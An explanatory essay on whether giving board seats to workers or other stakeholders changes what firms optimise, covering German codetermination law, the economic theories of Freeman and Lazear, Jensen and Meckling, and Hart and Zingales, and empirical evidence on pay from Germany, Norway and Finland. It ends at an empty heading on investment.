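# Does changing who sits on the board change what a firm optimises?

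## What does a board decide, and what is a firm's objective?

A company's board of directors has final authority over its management. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who hire a chief executive to run the business day to day. Many proposals to reform companies would give some or all of the votes for directors to workers, customers, public officials or charities. Supporters hope that a board with a different electorate (the people or bodies with the right to choose and remove directors) will steer the company toward different goals.

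Several European countries have required board seats for workers for decades. Two leading AI developers also have unusual ways of choosing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. Whether such arrangements change what firms do is an empirical question, and judging the evidence requires some knowledge of company law and a little statistics.

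### What boards do

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the main functions of a board in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. The board guides strategy, reviews budgets and oversees large investments and acquisitions. It decides how much risk the company will accept. It selects the chief executive, sets executive pay, and replaces executives when necessary. Under the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise.

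Delaware courts will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most directors have no conflicting interest and they act with due care and in good faith. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, calls this the "business judgment rule". Directors, rather than courts, therefore usually choose between two lawful plans, which is the basic reason to think it matters who chose the directors.

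There are also reasons to expect a change in board membership to have less effect. Sitting directors shape the ballot, since the OECD gives the board or its nomination committee the job of finding candidates and proposing them to shareholders, although shareholders may nominate their own. Once elected, directors are not supposed to act as delegates. The OECD warns against boards that behave as "an assembly of individual representatives from various constituencies". Sadowski (2021) explains in *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany* that German law similarly puts the company's interest ahead of any special interest of an individual board member. Strictly speaking, a worker director who votes to benefit the workforce at the company's expense is doing the job wrong, though directors may not always meet this standard.

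### One tier or two

An American company has a one-tier board, on which executives and outside directors can sit together. Germany divides the board's work between two bodies. Of the 52 jurisdictions that the OECD (2025) compared, 24 use one tier, seven use two, 18 let companies choose, and three offer further hybrid options.

Germany's Stock Corporation Act, which juris publishes in English translation, strictly separates management from supervision. A management board runs the company on its own responsibility. A supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years, sets their pay and monitors them. Nobody may sit on both boards. The supervisory board cannot take over management, but certain types of transaction need its consent. If it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to overrule it, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. The supervisory board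 can dismiss a manager only for "grave cause", such as gross dereliction of duty, inability to manage, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting.

The workforce has no equivalent of either shareholder vote. A German worker director is therefore further from daily operations than an American board member, and shareholders keep some power outside the supervisory board.

### The German seat rules

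Worker directors are voting board members chosen by employees or their representatives. Under the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), they hold a third of the supervisory seats in companies with more than 500 employees. Some smaller stock corporations must also comply if they registered before 10 August 1994, a cut-off that economists have since used in research. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) applies instead, and the share rises to half. Both laws exempt media companies and companies with directly political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims.

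Workers hold half the seats in these firms, an arrangement known as parity, but shareholders have more power. The smallest board under the 1976 Act has 12 members: six for the shareholders, four employees of the company and two trade unionists. One of the four employees must come from the executive staff, so the workers' half includes a manager. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If no candidate reaches that, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the workers' side picks the deputy. When a vote ties, the board votes again, and if the second vote also ties, the chair, but never the deputy, gets an extra vote.

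Hiring a chief executive takes longer. Suppose all six shareholder representatives want a candidate whom all six worker directors oppose. The candidate needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, on the first ballot and gets only six. A committee of four, normally two from each side, then has a month to make a proposal. On the second ballot the candidate needs seven votes and again gets six. On the third ballot the chair votes twice, and the shareholders win seven to six.

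Boards seldom go that far. Sadowski reports that a researcher named Raabe interviewed 89 supervisory board members of Germany's largest listed companies in 2005 and 2006. They said they strongly preferred consensus, and that a candidate for the management board usually withdrew if the workers' side resisted. They also said chairs used the casting vote mostly during heavy restructuring. Board members may well exaggerate how harmonious their boards are, but the interviews suggest that worker directors have more say over appointments than the voting rules alone give them.

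Germany's rules on employee board representation are among the strongest in Europe. *Board level employee representation*, a comparison of 30 countries by worker-participation.eu, counts 14 that require employee-chosen board members in both private and public companies. The minimum company size ranges from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg, and the most common share is a third of the seats. Germany's older rules for coal, steel and mining go further than its 1976 Act. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) treats them as the only example, and a limited one, of full parity in any country with such laws.

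### Neighbouring legal forms

Codetermination gives workers legal rights to share in running a firm. Its two forms are worker directors and works councils. A works council is an elected body of employees, separate from the board, with rights over workplace matters. The German *Works Constitution Act* (2001) provides for one in any establishment with at least five permanent employees, but many have none. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) puts coverage at about 40 percent of German workers. Councils share decisions over working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures, but they do not choose the chief executive.

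Supervisory boards and works councils are formally distinct, but the same people often sit on both. Sadowski cites a large survey in which 97 percent of employee representatives on supervisory boards also belonged to a works council. This overlap makes it hard to attribute an outcome to the board seat alone.

A worker cooperative, which economists also call a labour-managed firm, gives workers much more control than either. They hold most or all of the votes, usually one per member, so they can elect the whole board. A stakeholder board reserves seats for groups other than shareholders, such as workers, customers or the public, and each group's influence depends on how many seats it gets.

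A public benefit corporation is an American for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholder returns against a stated public purpose. This form changes the directors' duty, but shareholders still elect the directors unless the founders arrange something else.

### Objective, constraint or information

A firm's written purpose is poor evidence of what it pursues. Phrases such as "the best interests of the company" are compatible with a very wide range of conduct. Jäger and colleagues point out that American law does not enshrine shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a firm solely for its owners' benefit, and that it spread as an academic doctrine from the 1970s on. It has nevertheless dominated American thinking about companies ever since.

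Here a firm's objective means what its choices show it to be pursuing when goals conflict, whatever its charter says. The goals have to conflict because otherwise boards with different objectives can make the same choice. If a firm raises wages and its profits also rise because fewer people quit, a board that cares only about profit and a board that cares about workers would both have approved the raise, so we can't tell from it which kind of board the firm has.

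Borrowing from the political scientist Ernst Fraenkel, Sadowski argues that a codetermined board has no objective fixed in advance. Its members answer to different groups and form coalitions that shift from issue to issue, and they have a common interest only once they have struck a deal. This seems right as a description of the bargaining. It is less of a problem for measurement, because a series of deals still shows whose interests tend to give way. But a mixed board's objective may be a rough average over many deals, and less stable than the word "objective" suggests.

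A harder problem is that a firm can change its conduct without changing its objective. If a manufacturer with a new worker director drops its plan to close a plant, three quite different explanations are possible.

*Better information.* The worker director tells the board that the plant's staff maintain equipment that two other plants depend on. The managers had assumed that closing the plant would save €5 million, but it would cost €12 million. The board still has the same objective but now knows more about how to achieve it.

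*A new constraint* can change what a board does without changing what it wants. If an agreement with the union forbids closures for five years, the board keeps the plant open but would still prefer to close it, and does so when the agreement lapses. Directors face an everyday constraint of this kind under Delaware law, which lets them seek profit but not by having the company break the law.

A firm has a new objective when its board could close a plant and knows that doing so would add €3 million a year to profit, but keeps it open because a majority of directors values the jobs more than the money.

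A board might keep a plant open because it has better information, because a constraint requires it, or because its objective has changed. An outsider sees the same decision in each case, but the board's later decisions will depend on the reason. A board acting on better information will close the plant once the facts favour closure. A constraint protects what its wording covers for as long as it lasts, and a board that resents it will look for gaps. Only a new objective carries over to cases nobody anticipated. A reformer who wants a company to behave well in unforeseen situations therefore needs more than evidence that its conduct changed once.

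When a board bargains, it becomes harder to tell a constraint from an objective. Sadowski notes that managers facing a tied vote may win the workers' consent by making concessions on matters where workers have no legal say. The shareholders' side treats these concessions as a constraint, much like a tax, but seen from outside, the company as a whole has begun to give workers' interests more weight.

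### Telling cause from selection

Comparing firms that have worker directors with firms that don't is a misleading way to measure what those directors do, because the two groups differed to begin with. Economists call this problem selection. For example, every German firm under the 1976 Act has more than 2,000 employees, and large firms tend to pay more than small ones whoever sits on the board. Selection also affects comparisons between countries. Jäger and colleagues find that codetermination laws were more likely to arise where employers and workers already cooperated, so the laws may not be the cause of peaceful labour relations in those countries.

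Difference-in-differences gets around this by comparing changes instead of levels. Take an invented case in which a law gives workers board seats in stock corporations and exempts limited liability companies:

| Average annual pay | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock corporations (new worker directors) | €40,000 | €44,000 | +€4,000 |
| Limited liability companies (exempt) | €36,000 | €39,000 | +€3,000 |

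After the law, pay was €5,000 a year higher in stock corporations than in the other group, but €4,000 of that gap existed already. Pay in stock corporations had risen by €4,000, while pay in the other group had risen by €3,000. The method subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the remaining €1,000 to worker directors. The estimate is valid only if pay in both groups would have risen by the same amount without the law. If stock corporations were in booming industries, the boom accounts for some or all of the €1,000.

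Regression discontinuity compares firms just below a legal threshold with firms just above it. A firm with 1,990 employees is much like one with 2,010, but only the larger must give workers half the board seats. Suppose, with made-up figures, that investment per employee rises smoothly with firm size, from €9,000 in firms with 1,500 employees to €9,500 in firms just short of 2,000. If the extra worker seats had no effect, firms just past 2,000 should also invest about €9,500 per employee. If they invest €9,200, the estimated effect is a fall of €300, or about 3 percent.

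The design fails if firms keep their headcount down to avoid the rule, because firms on either side of the threshold would then differ in their attitude to worker directors. Jäger and Schoefer report that firms do not appear to bunch just below such thresholds. In Germany, firms with just under 2,000 employees already give workers a third of the seats, so the comparison measures the effect of going from a third to a half, not from no worker directors to some.

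Both methods can also miss effects that spread between firms, because they compare firms within one economy. If a law raises pay at the firms it covers, competitors may have to match it to keep their staff, which would narrow the gap between the groups and hide a real effect. Jäger and colleagues looked for such economy-wide effects by comparing whole countries before and after reforms. They found none, but with few countries and imprecise estimates they could not rule them out.

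### What "no effect" means

Researchers who report no effect have usually found an estimate near zero, with a confidence interval that gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95 percent intervals would contain the true effect.

A null result is more informative when its confidence interval is narrow. Jäger and Schoefer's estimate of the effect of one-third representation on German wages is close to zero, and they can rule out increases larger than about 4 percent. The usual estimates of the American union wage premium are 10 to 20 percent, so worker directors in these firms clearly did not raise wages by that much. A 2 percent raise, or €800 a year on a €40,000 salary, remains possible. If a study of investment had an interval from minus 15 to plus 15 percent, its summary might also read "no significant effect",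 but the data would be consistent with a 15 percent fall in investment.

Even a precise estimate applies only to the outcome and the share of board seats that the researchers studied. An estimate of the effect on wages does not show the effect on pollution, and a result for workers holding a third of the seats does not show what would happen if they held a majority. If wages stay flat, the estimate also does not show whether worker directors came to want what the shareholders wanted or pressed for higher pay and lost the vote.

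## Why might new directors change a firm's choices?

Economists argued about worker directors for decades before they had good data on them. Some expected workers to take capital out of firms. Others expected better decisions and steadier jobs, or long quarrels in the boardroom. They reasoned mostly from incentives, asking what a new group of voters would gain or lose from each decision and whether anyone could trust the promises people made.

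### Hold-up

Hold-up means taking a larger share of the returns after someone else has sunk money into an investment. Suppose a machine costs €100, has no resale value, and will bring in €120 after running costs. Shareholders who keep the whole €120 make €20, so they buy it. But if worker directors can later push through raises that absorb €30, shareholders get back only €90, so they don't buy it, and the workers don't get those raises either. The workers would do better to promise in advance to take only €10. But shareholders know that workers will have an incentive to ask for more once the machine is running, so the promise alone may not persuade them to buy it.

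Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, examined codetermination and labour-managed firms. In a passage that Jäger and Schoefer quote, they predicted that workers would begin "eating it up" by turning the firm's assets into consumption or personal wealth. They expected that firms would then struggle to raise capital, leaving the country with less capital, more unemployment and lower labour income.

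The argument depends on workers being able to raise their own pay. If an industry-wide union agreement sets most of the wage, or shareholders can win every vote, a board seat does little to help workers take a bigger share. The argument also depends on the investment being hard to reverse. If workers demand too much, a firm can sell its delivery vans, but it would struggle to sell a used blast furnace. Jäger and Schoefer found no fall in investment among German firms with one-third representation, where worker directors do not set wages directly.

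Defenders of shareholder control add that shareholders need votes most, because they receive whatever remains after the firm has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers, and no contract can fix that amount in advance. But workers also make investments that contracts protect badly. As Jäger and colleagues explain, firms often rely on unwritten promises of promotion and higher pay to get people to learn skills that are useful nowhere else. After a worker has spent five years learning one company's systems, the company can break its promise. Worker directors might prevent this kind of hold-up by shareholders. *Class Struggle Inside the Firm*, a study of German codetermination, starts from the principle that when contracts are incomplete, control should go to the group whose interests most need protection. Whether that group is the shareholders or the workers could vary by industry.

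### Who gains from sharing power

Jensen and Meckling also made an argument that requires no assumptions about machines or wages. If codetermination made firms more productive, shareholders would adopt it voluntarily. Shareholders rarely do, so codetermination probably doesn't make firms more productive.

Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, showed why this inference can fail. Their reasoning applies to any institution that gives workers power inside a firm. Some worker power raises the total surplus by improving decisions, but too much lowers it because managers lose control. The workers' share of the surplus keeps rising as their power grows. The figures below are invented to fit these assumptions.

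| Workers' power | Total surplus | Workers' share | Workers get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Weak | 110 | 15% | 16.5 | 93.5 |
| Medium | 120 | 25% | 30 | 90 |
| Strong | 115 | 40% | 46 | 69 |

The total surplus is largest when the council has medium power, but shareholders would choose a weak council and workers a strong one. Elections, meetings and time off for representatives also cost money. If they cost 5, shareholders with a weak council get 85 percent of the remaining 105, or about 89, which is less than the 90 they get with no council. They would therefore set up no council, although a medium one would produce a surplus of 115 after costs.

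Freeman and Lazear acknowledge in a footnote that workers could accept lower pay in return for more power. In the table, moving from weak to medium power gains workers 13.5 and costs shareholders 3.5, so both sides would be better off if workers took 5 less in pay in exchange. The model rules out such deals by assumption. In practice they may be hard to strike, since workers who gain power can use it to win back the pay they gave up. The absence of voluntary codetermination is still some evidence against it, but much weaker evidence than Jensen and Meckling supposed. Jäger and colleagues add that American labour law sharply restricts such arrangements, and that a firm adopting codetermination alone might narrow its pay scale and lose its best-paid staff to competitors.

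### Shared information

Freeman and Lazear also showed how worker power could raise the surplus itself. In one model, a firm has good and bad years, and in a bad year it survives only if people work fast. Managers know which kind of year it is but workers do not, and managers would like fast work every year.

Suppose a worker values a job at normal pace at 10, a job at fast pace at 8, and losing the job at 3, and that four years in five are good. Workers who always insist on the normal pace average 8.6 (four fifths of 10 plus one fifth of 3), which beats the 8 they would get by always working fast. So it makes sense for them to ignore the managers' warnings, which they can't verify, and the firm closes in the first bad year. If worker representatives could check the accounts, workers would speed up only in bad years. Workers would then average 9.6, and shareholders would also benefit because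 the firm would stay open.

Opening the books does not always benefit both sides. With these values, workers insist on the normal pace only if more than about 71 percent of years are good. If only 60 percent are good, they work fast every year to be safe, and opening the books would let them slow down in good years at the shareholders' expense. Firms therefore disclose less than would be best for the two sides together. Interviews by Freeman and the researcher Joel Rogers fit this pattern, since several managers praised works councils for conveying bad news to staff but none praised them for sharing good news.

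Workers also pass information up to managers. One company told its works council how much it had to save to keep an engineering facility open, and the workers found savings that managers had thought impossible. Workers offer such ideas more readily when they have some say over how the firm uses them, because otherwise a suggestion for faster work may lead to a higher quota.

Consultation takes time, and Freeman and Lazear illustrate the tradeoff with an example from American football. A team has time to attempt two passes, or only one if it stops to confer. One attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is slightly better than two hurried attempts at 29 percent each, which give just under a 50 percent chance of at least one success. Consultation can therefore be worthwhile even when it halves the number of attempts, provided each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

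### Insurance

Workers usually have less wealth than investors and are less willing to bear risk, as Putterman (2006) notes in *Labor-Managed Firms*. An investor can own shares in a hundred companies, but most people have one job. Workers could therefore accept lower pay in exchange for the firm protecting them from bad years.

A worker might earn €40,000 in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year demand slumps, the firm lays the worker off, and benefits and odd jobs bring in €20,000. That averages €38,000 a year, but a cautious person might prefer a guaranteed €37,000. The firm would prefer it too, because it would gain €15,000 over the decade. It would save €3,000 in each normal year, or €27,000 in all, and lose €12,000 in the slump by paying €37,000 for work worth perhaps €25,000.

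In the tenth year, shareholders can save €12,000 by breaking the promise. Workers who foresee this will refuse the lower wage. Worker directors who can block or delay layoffs make the promise easier to believe, so both sides may gain from having them on the board. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) similarly suggest in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* that people may accept lower wages in cooperatives because they expect safer jobs. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025) found in *A Seat at the Table* that after a French reform gave workers board seats, fewer people left their jobs and pay barely changed, which is compatible with insurance but does not prove it.

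Worker directors might also protect jobs by making the firm more cautious. A project with an even chance of earning €30 million or losing €20 million is worth €5 million on average, and a shareholder with a diversified portfolio would take it. Workers would vote against it if they would lose their jobs in the bad case and see little of the €30 million in the good one. On the other hand, a firm that keeps everyone on through a slump has costs it cannot cut, so its profits may swing more and its shareholders may bear more risk.

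### A cooperative that maximises income per worker

Workers' interests should show most clearly in a cooperative, which they control outright. *The Firm in Illyria* (Ward 1977, first published in 1958) models such a firm on Yugoslavia's worker-managed enterprises. The firm chooses the number of members that maximises income per member, whereas a conventional firm chooses the number of workers that maximises profit.

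Take a firm with fixed costs of 100 and revenue of 20p√L, where p is the price of its product and L is the number of workers. The square root means that each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per member of the cooperative is:

(20p√L − 100) ÷ L

Income per member is highest when L = 100/p². At a price of 1, the cooperative has 100 members, earns 200, pays its fixed costs and gives each member 1. A conventional firm that pays a wage of 1 hires until the last worker adds exactly 1 to revenue, at L = 100p², so at a price of 1 it also has 100 workers. If the price rises to 1.25, the cooperative shrinks to 64 members and the conventional firm grows to about 156 workers.

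| | Price 1 | Price 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: members | 100 | 64 |
| Cooperative: income per member | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Cooperative: output | 200 | 160 |
| Conventional firm: workers | 100 | 156 |
| Conventional firm: wage | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conventional firm: output | 200 | 250 |

In the model, the cooperative makes less of the product when customers want more of it. Members accept one another partly because each helps to pay the fixed costs. A higher price makes those costs easier to cover, so a large membership becomes less useful. The cooperative also responds oddly to higher fixed costs. If they rise from 100 to 110 at a price of 1, it grows to 121 members, while the conventional firm still wants 100 workers for as long as it stays open.

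A real cooperative seems unlikely to behave like this, perhaps because each member would risk expulsion for a small gain. If all 100 members stayed after the price rise, each would earn 1.50. Expelling 36 of them would raise the income of those who remain to about 1.56, a gain of 4 percent. A member who doesn't know who will be expelled, and who could earn 1 elsewhere, can expect about 1.36 from voting for the expulsions and 1.50 from voting against. Putterman lists other factors that weaken or reverse the prediction, including flexible working hours, inputs other than labour, and the freedom to move people between products. He reports that researchers have not found cooperatives cutting output when prices rise.

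A milder version of the idea is more plausible. Pencavel and colleagues point out that a conventional firm pays a wage set by the market, so it responds to a change in demand by hiring or firing. A cooperative divides whatever it earns among its members, so its pay should move more with demand than a conventional firm's, and its employment should move less.

Cooperatives may also invest too little, for a reason unrelated to hold-up. Bowles and Gintis (1993) discuss earlier work on firms whose workers lose all claim to the capital when they leave. If a machine costs €100 and returns €20 a year for ten years, a member who will retire in four years would receive only €80 of the €200 and so votes against it. Putterman explains that this comes from the ownership rules, not from worker control as such. If members could sell their places, or were paid for past investments when they left, they would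 have a reason to care about the returns in years five to ten.

### Voters who want different things

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, thought the main problem with worker control arose in the boardroom. In his account, investors all want the firm's market value to be as high as possible, while workers care about pay, job security and working conditions, and differ in how they rank them. Putterman gives this argument as one possible explanation for why investors control most firms.

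Disagreement can slow a board down or, worse, leave it with no stable majority choice. For example, three equal-sized groups of workers might disagree about how to spend a surplus. Older workers rank job guarantees first, then safer equipment, then raises. Shift workers put equipment first, then raises, then guarantees. Younger workers want raises, then guarantees, then equipment. Two of the three groups prefer guarantees to equipment, two prefer equipment to raises, and two prefer raises to guarantees. Each option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes.

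Majorities can also benefit at a minority's expense. If three workers each produce 30 and two each produce 55, equal pay gives everyone 40. The three will vote for it, and the two may leave. Putterman cites a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which less productive members flatten pay in this way, giving the most productive less reason to stay.

Worker directors can misjudge what their fellow workers want, too. Freeman and Lazear calculate that if 60 percent of a workforce favours an option, a randomly chosen group of five will have a majority against it about 32 percent of the time. Elections should do better than a random draw, though candidates may have unusual views or an unusual dislike of their jobs.

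Hansmann's argument applies mainly to firms that workers fully control. On a board where workers hold a third of the seats, shareholders can outvote them, and any disagreement among workers may make that easier. He also seems to overstate how closely investors' interests align. A shareholder in a carmaker who is about to buy one of its cars wants low prices, and a shareholder who works there wants high wages. Even shareholders with no other tie to a company may want more from it than money.

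### Shareholders who care about more than profit

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that many people pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken. Someone who spends their own money to reduce harm may want a company they partly own to do the same. The usual reply, that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes, works if a donation can undo the damage just as cheaply. It works badly for a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines, because refusing to sell them may prevent more harm than donating the profits to a gun control campaign.

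In their model a company chooses between a clean policy and a dirty one. Each shareholder puts some weight, between 0 and 1, on the damage to other people. A shareholder votes for the clean policy if

weight on damage > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage

Suppose the clean policy earns $100 and harms nobody, while the dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The extra $50 of profit is 5/6 of the damage, so only shareholders who put a weight above 5/6 on the damage vote for the clean policy. If the dirty policy did $200 of damage, any weight above 1/4 would be enough.

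Hart and Zingales assume that people apply this weight only when they feel responsible for the outcome. A person may vote against pollution and still hold shares in a polluter. They cite some evidence for this assumption, including an experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might visit.

Without a shareholder vote, a company whose shareholders mostly prefer the clean policy can end up with the dirty one. A bidder offers $120 for the clean company, which is worth $100, and plans to pay less to buy out anyone who refuses. Each small shareholder sells, reasoning that one sale will not decide the outcome. The bidder then switches to the dirty policy, which raises the company's value to $150, and makes $30. Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company for $150 and clean it up, because it would then be worth $100.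 Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They note that American court rulings and takeover defences have made such bids much harder, although directors who believe they must maximise market value can produce the same drift.

A company with the same shareholders might still change a policy if its directors asked them to vote on it directly. Whether it would depends on how much those shareholders care about the policy.

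### Who counts the harm to outsiders?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the firm's decision. Suppose a project would earn shareholders 10, cost workers 1 in worse conditions, and cost people outside the firm 15. The net loss is 6. Whether the firm goes ahead depends on whose gains and losses the decision-makers count.

| Who decides | What they count | Decision |
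|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +10 | Accept |
| Shareholders and workers, with equal weight | half of (10 − 1) = +4.5 | Accept |
| Worker majority with no shares | −1 | Reject |
| Worker majority holding 20% of the shares | 2 − 1 = +1 | Accept |
| Shareholders and outsiders, with equal weight | half of (10 − 15) = −2.5 | Reject |

Workers without shares make the right decision here, but they ignore the harm to outsiders. They would still reject the project if it harmed nobody else, and they would accept it if it paid them 1, even with the same damage to outsiders. Shareholders could also change the workers' minds by offering them 2 of the 10. Giving workers a fifth of the shares makes them count part of the profit, so they accept the project. Reformers sometimes favour employee shares because people who control a firm without owning it may be careless with the owners' money. *Ownership and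 control rights in democratic firms* (Gonzalez-Ricoy) examines that problem in European codetermination. Shares may well ease the conflict between workers and owners, but they don't protect outsiders from the damage.

Outsiders' losses enter the decision only if outsiders have some weight in it, or if someone with weight cares about them. Let outsiders have a weight of w in a bargain with shareholders, who have the rest. The project fails if

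15w > 10(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 40 percent. If workers join the bargain, and they and the shareholders split the remaining weight equally, outsiders need only about 23 percent, because some of the weight that favoured the project now belongs to people who lose from it.

A minority of board seats gives outsiders bargaining weight only if their directors also have a veto or something to trade. If outsiders hold 45 percent of the seats and the shareholders' directors hold the rest, the shareholders' directors can otherwise approve the project by simple majority every time. Shareholders who care about others could reject the project even if outsiders had no seats. By Hart and Zingales's formula, they would do so if they put a weight of more than two thirds on the outsiders' loss of 15.

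### Predictions that data can test

These ideas imply different patterns in what firms do.

| Idea | Pay and jobs | Investment | Risk | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Pay rises at first, then suffers as capital shrinks | Falls, most where assets are hard to resell | No clear prediction | No direct effect |
| Shared information | Both may rise with productivity | Steady or higher | Fewer closures in bad years | No direct effect |
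| Insurance | Pay flat or lower, fewer layoffs | More in firm-specific skills | Safer projects, but labour costs that are harder to cut | No direct effect |
| Income per worker | Pay follows product prices, and jobs respond less | Lower if members lose their stake on leaving | Members' pay varies more | No direct effect |
| Divided voters | Narrower pay gaps | Slower decisions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
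| Shareholders who care about harm | No clear prediction | Less in harmful projects | No clear prediction | Fall if shareholders vote on the policy |

Average pay is a poor way to tell insurance from hold-up, since workers whose pay stays flat may have traded raises for security or failed to win any. Layoffs during a slump are more revealing, because insurance is worth nothing to workers if the firm dismisses them as readily as its competitors do. To detect hold-up, researchers should look at investment in assets with little resale value, where shareholders have the most to fear.

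To understand how worker directors affect a firm's externalities, it helps to compare harm that reaches the workforce with harm that doesn't. Dust inside a factory damages the workers' lungs, while smoke from a tall chimney may come down 50 kilometres away. If these directors reduce the dust but not the smoke, they are probably looking after the workers who elected them. If they reduce both, and the same equipment doesn't deal with both, somebody on the board is giving weight to people who don't vote for directors.

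## Do worker directors change pay, investment and jobs?

The best evidence on worker directors comes from Germany, Norway, Finland and France, and mostly concerns boards where workers hold at most a third of the seats. On these boards, worker directors have little or no effect on pay. They do not seem to deter investment, and they may protect some jobs. The main evidence of harm comes from older research on large German companies where workers hold half the seats.

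### Pay

Before 1994, nearly every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board, however few people it employed. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they agreed to abolish it for new companies only. A small company that registered on 9 August 1994 must still have worker directors, while one that registered a day later has none unless it grows past 500 employees.

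In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared 229 West German stock corporations that registered within two years of the cut-off. To check whether slightly older companies pay differently for some other reason, they also looked at 12,639 limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect. The rule clearly changed who sat on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held 30 percent of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3 percent in those founded afterwards.

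A firm can have high average pay because it employs experienced people. The researchers therefore used data on people who change employers to estimate each firm's pay premium, which is how much more the same person earns there than at other firms. The premium was 1.1 percent higher in the companies with worker directors, with a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to +4.0 percent. Estimates for unadjusted wages were also near zero but much less precise, with intervals reaching about 10 percent in either direction. The gap between low-paid and high-paid staff did not change noticeably.

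The link between productivity and pay was nearly the same in companies with and without worker directors. In those without, 10 percent more output per worker went with about 0.7 percent more pay. If worker directors gave workers more bargaining power, pay should also rise more steeply with productivity in the companies that have them. These are mostly small firms, typically with about 50 employees, so the results may not apply to a company the size of Siemens.

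In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that people in Norwegian firms with worker directors earned about 16 percent more per hour than people in other firms. Much of that gap reflects who works where, so they also compared people who changed jobs. Workers who moved from a firm without worker directors to a firm with them gained 4.3 percent, compared with former colleagues who moved to another firm without them. Workers who moved in the opposite direction lost 3.4 percent.

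Workers who move to a firm with worker directors do earn more, but their new employer may differ in more than its board. Norwegian firms with worker directors are larger and more unionised, and such firms tend to pay more whether or not workers sit on the board. Controlling for firm size reduced the pay premium from 4.3 percent to 1.8 percent. Controlling for unionisation as well reduced it to 1.6 percent, which was still statistically significant. The premium fell to a statistically insignificant 0.8 percent only after further controls for industry, firm age, workforce make-up and other characteristics.

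To isolate the effect of worker directors on pay, Blandhol and colleagues compared firms that gained them for the first time with firms that gained them a few years later. Pay followed the same path in both groups. The researchers also used a Norwegian rule that lets workers demand a director once a firm has 30 employees. Pay did not jump at that threshold. The estimated difference was −0.9 percent, with an interval from about −2.5 to +0.7 percent.

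The threshold result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many workforces never use their right to board representation. Crossing the 30-employee threshold raised the share of workers with a board representative by only 9 percentage points. If the whole pay difference came from those 9 in 100 workers, the interval for the effect of having a worker director would run from about −28 to +8 percent. This calculation is rough, because firms that stay above 30 employees may pay differently for other reasons. But it suggests the comparison of earlier and later adopters is the more informative Norwegian test.

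Finland passed a less demanding law in 1991. It gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in top-level decisions, but let firms and workers negotiate the form. If talks failed, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on the board, the supervisory board or the management team, and the firm chose which body. Their representatives had no say over wages, strikes, or the hiring and pay of managers.

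In a 1992 survey of 300 Finnish firms, about 70 percent of those with representation had put workers on the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote. Only 22 percent had put them on the board of directors. Later surveys found many advisory councils, as well as board seats without equal voting rights. The Finnish results are therefore much better evidence of what happens when managers have to listen to workers than of what happens when workers vote.

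*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared Finnish firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. Because it grouped firms by their 1988 headcount, they could not have changed groups in response to the law. The pay premium rose by 1.6 percent more in the larger firms. Raises seem to have gone mainly to the lowest-paid workers, who got around 5 to 7 percent, while executives' pay did not change.

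Some of the larger firms had shrunk below 150 employees by 1991, and a few of the smaller ones had grown past that number, which dilutes the comparison. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 4.2 percent but makes it less precise.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on pay | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: registered before or after August 1994 | +1.1% | −1.8% to +4.0% |
| Norway: gained worker directors earlier or later | −0.3% | −3.0% to +2.4% |
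| Finland: above or below 150 employees in 1988 | +1.6% | −0.4% to +3.6% |
| Finland: adjusted for later changes in size | +4.2% | −0.7% to +9.1% |

A 2 percent raise is compatible with every row, and so is no raise at all.

Jäger, Schoefer and the economist Shakked Noy studied the economy-wide effects of ten major reforms, using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. They compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the reform. They found no significant change in wage growth, workers' share of national income, or growth in productivity and GDP per head. The estimates are imprecise, so they are mainly evidence against very large effects.

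### Investment

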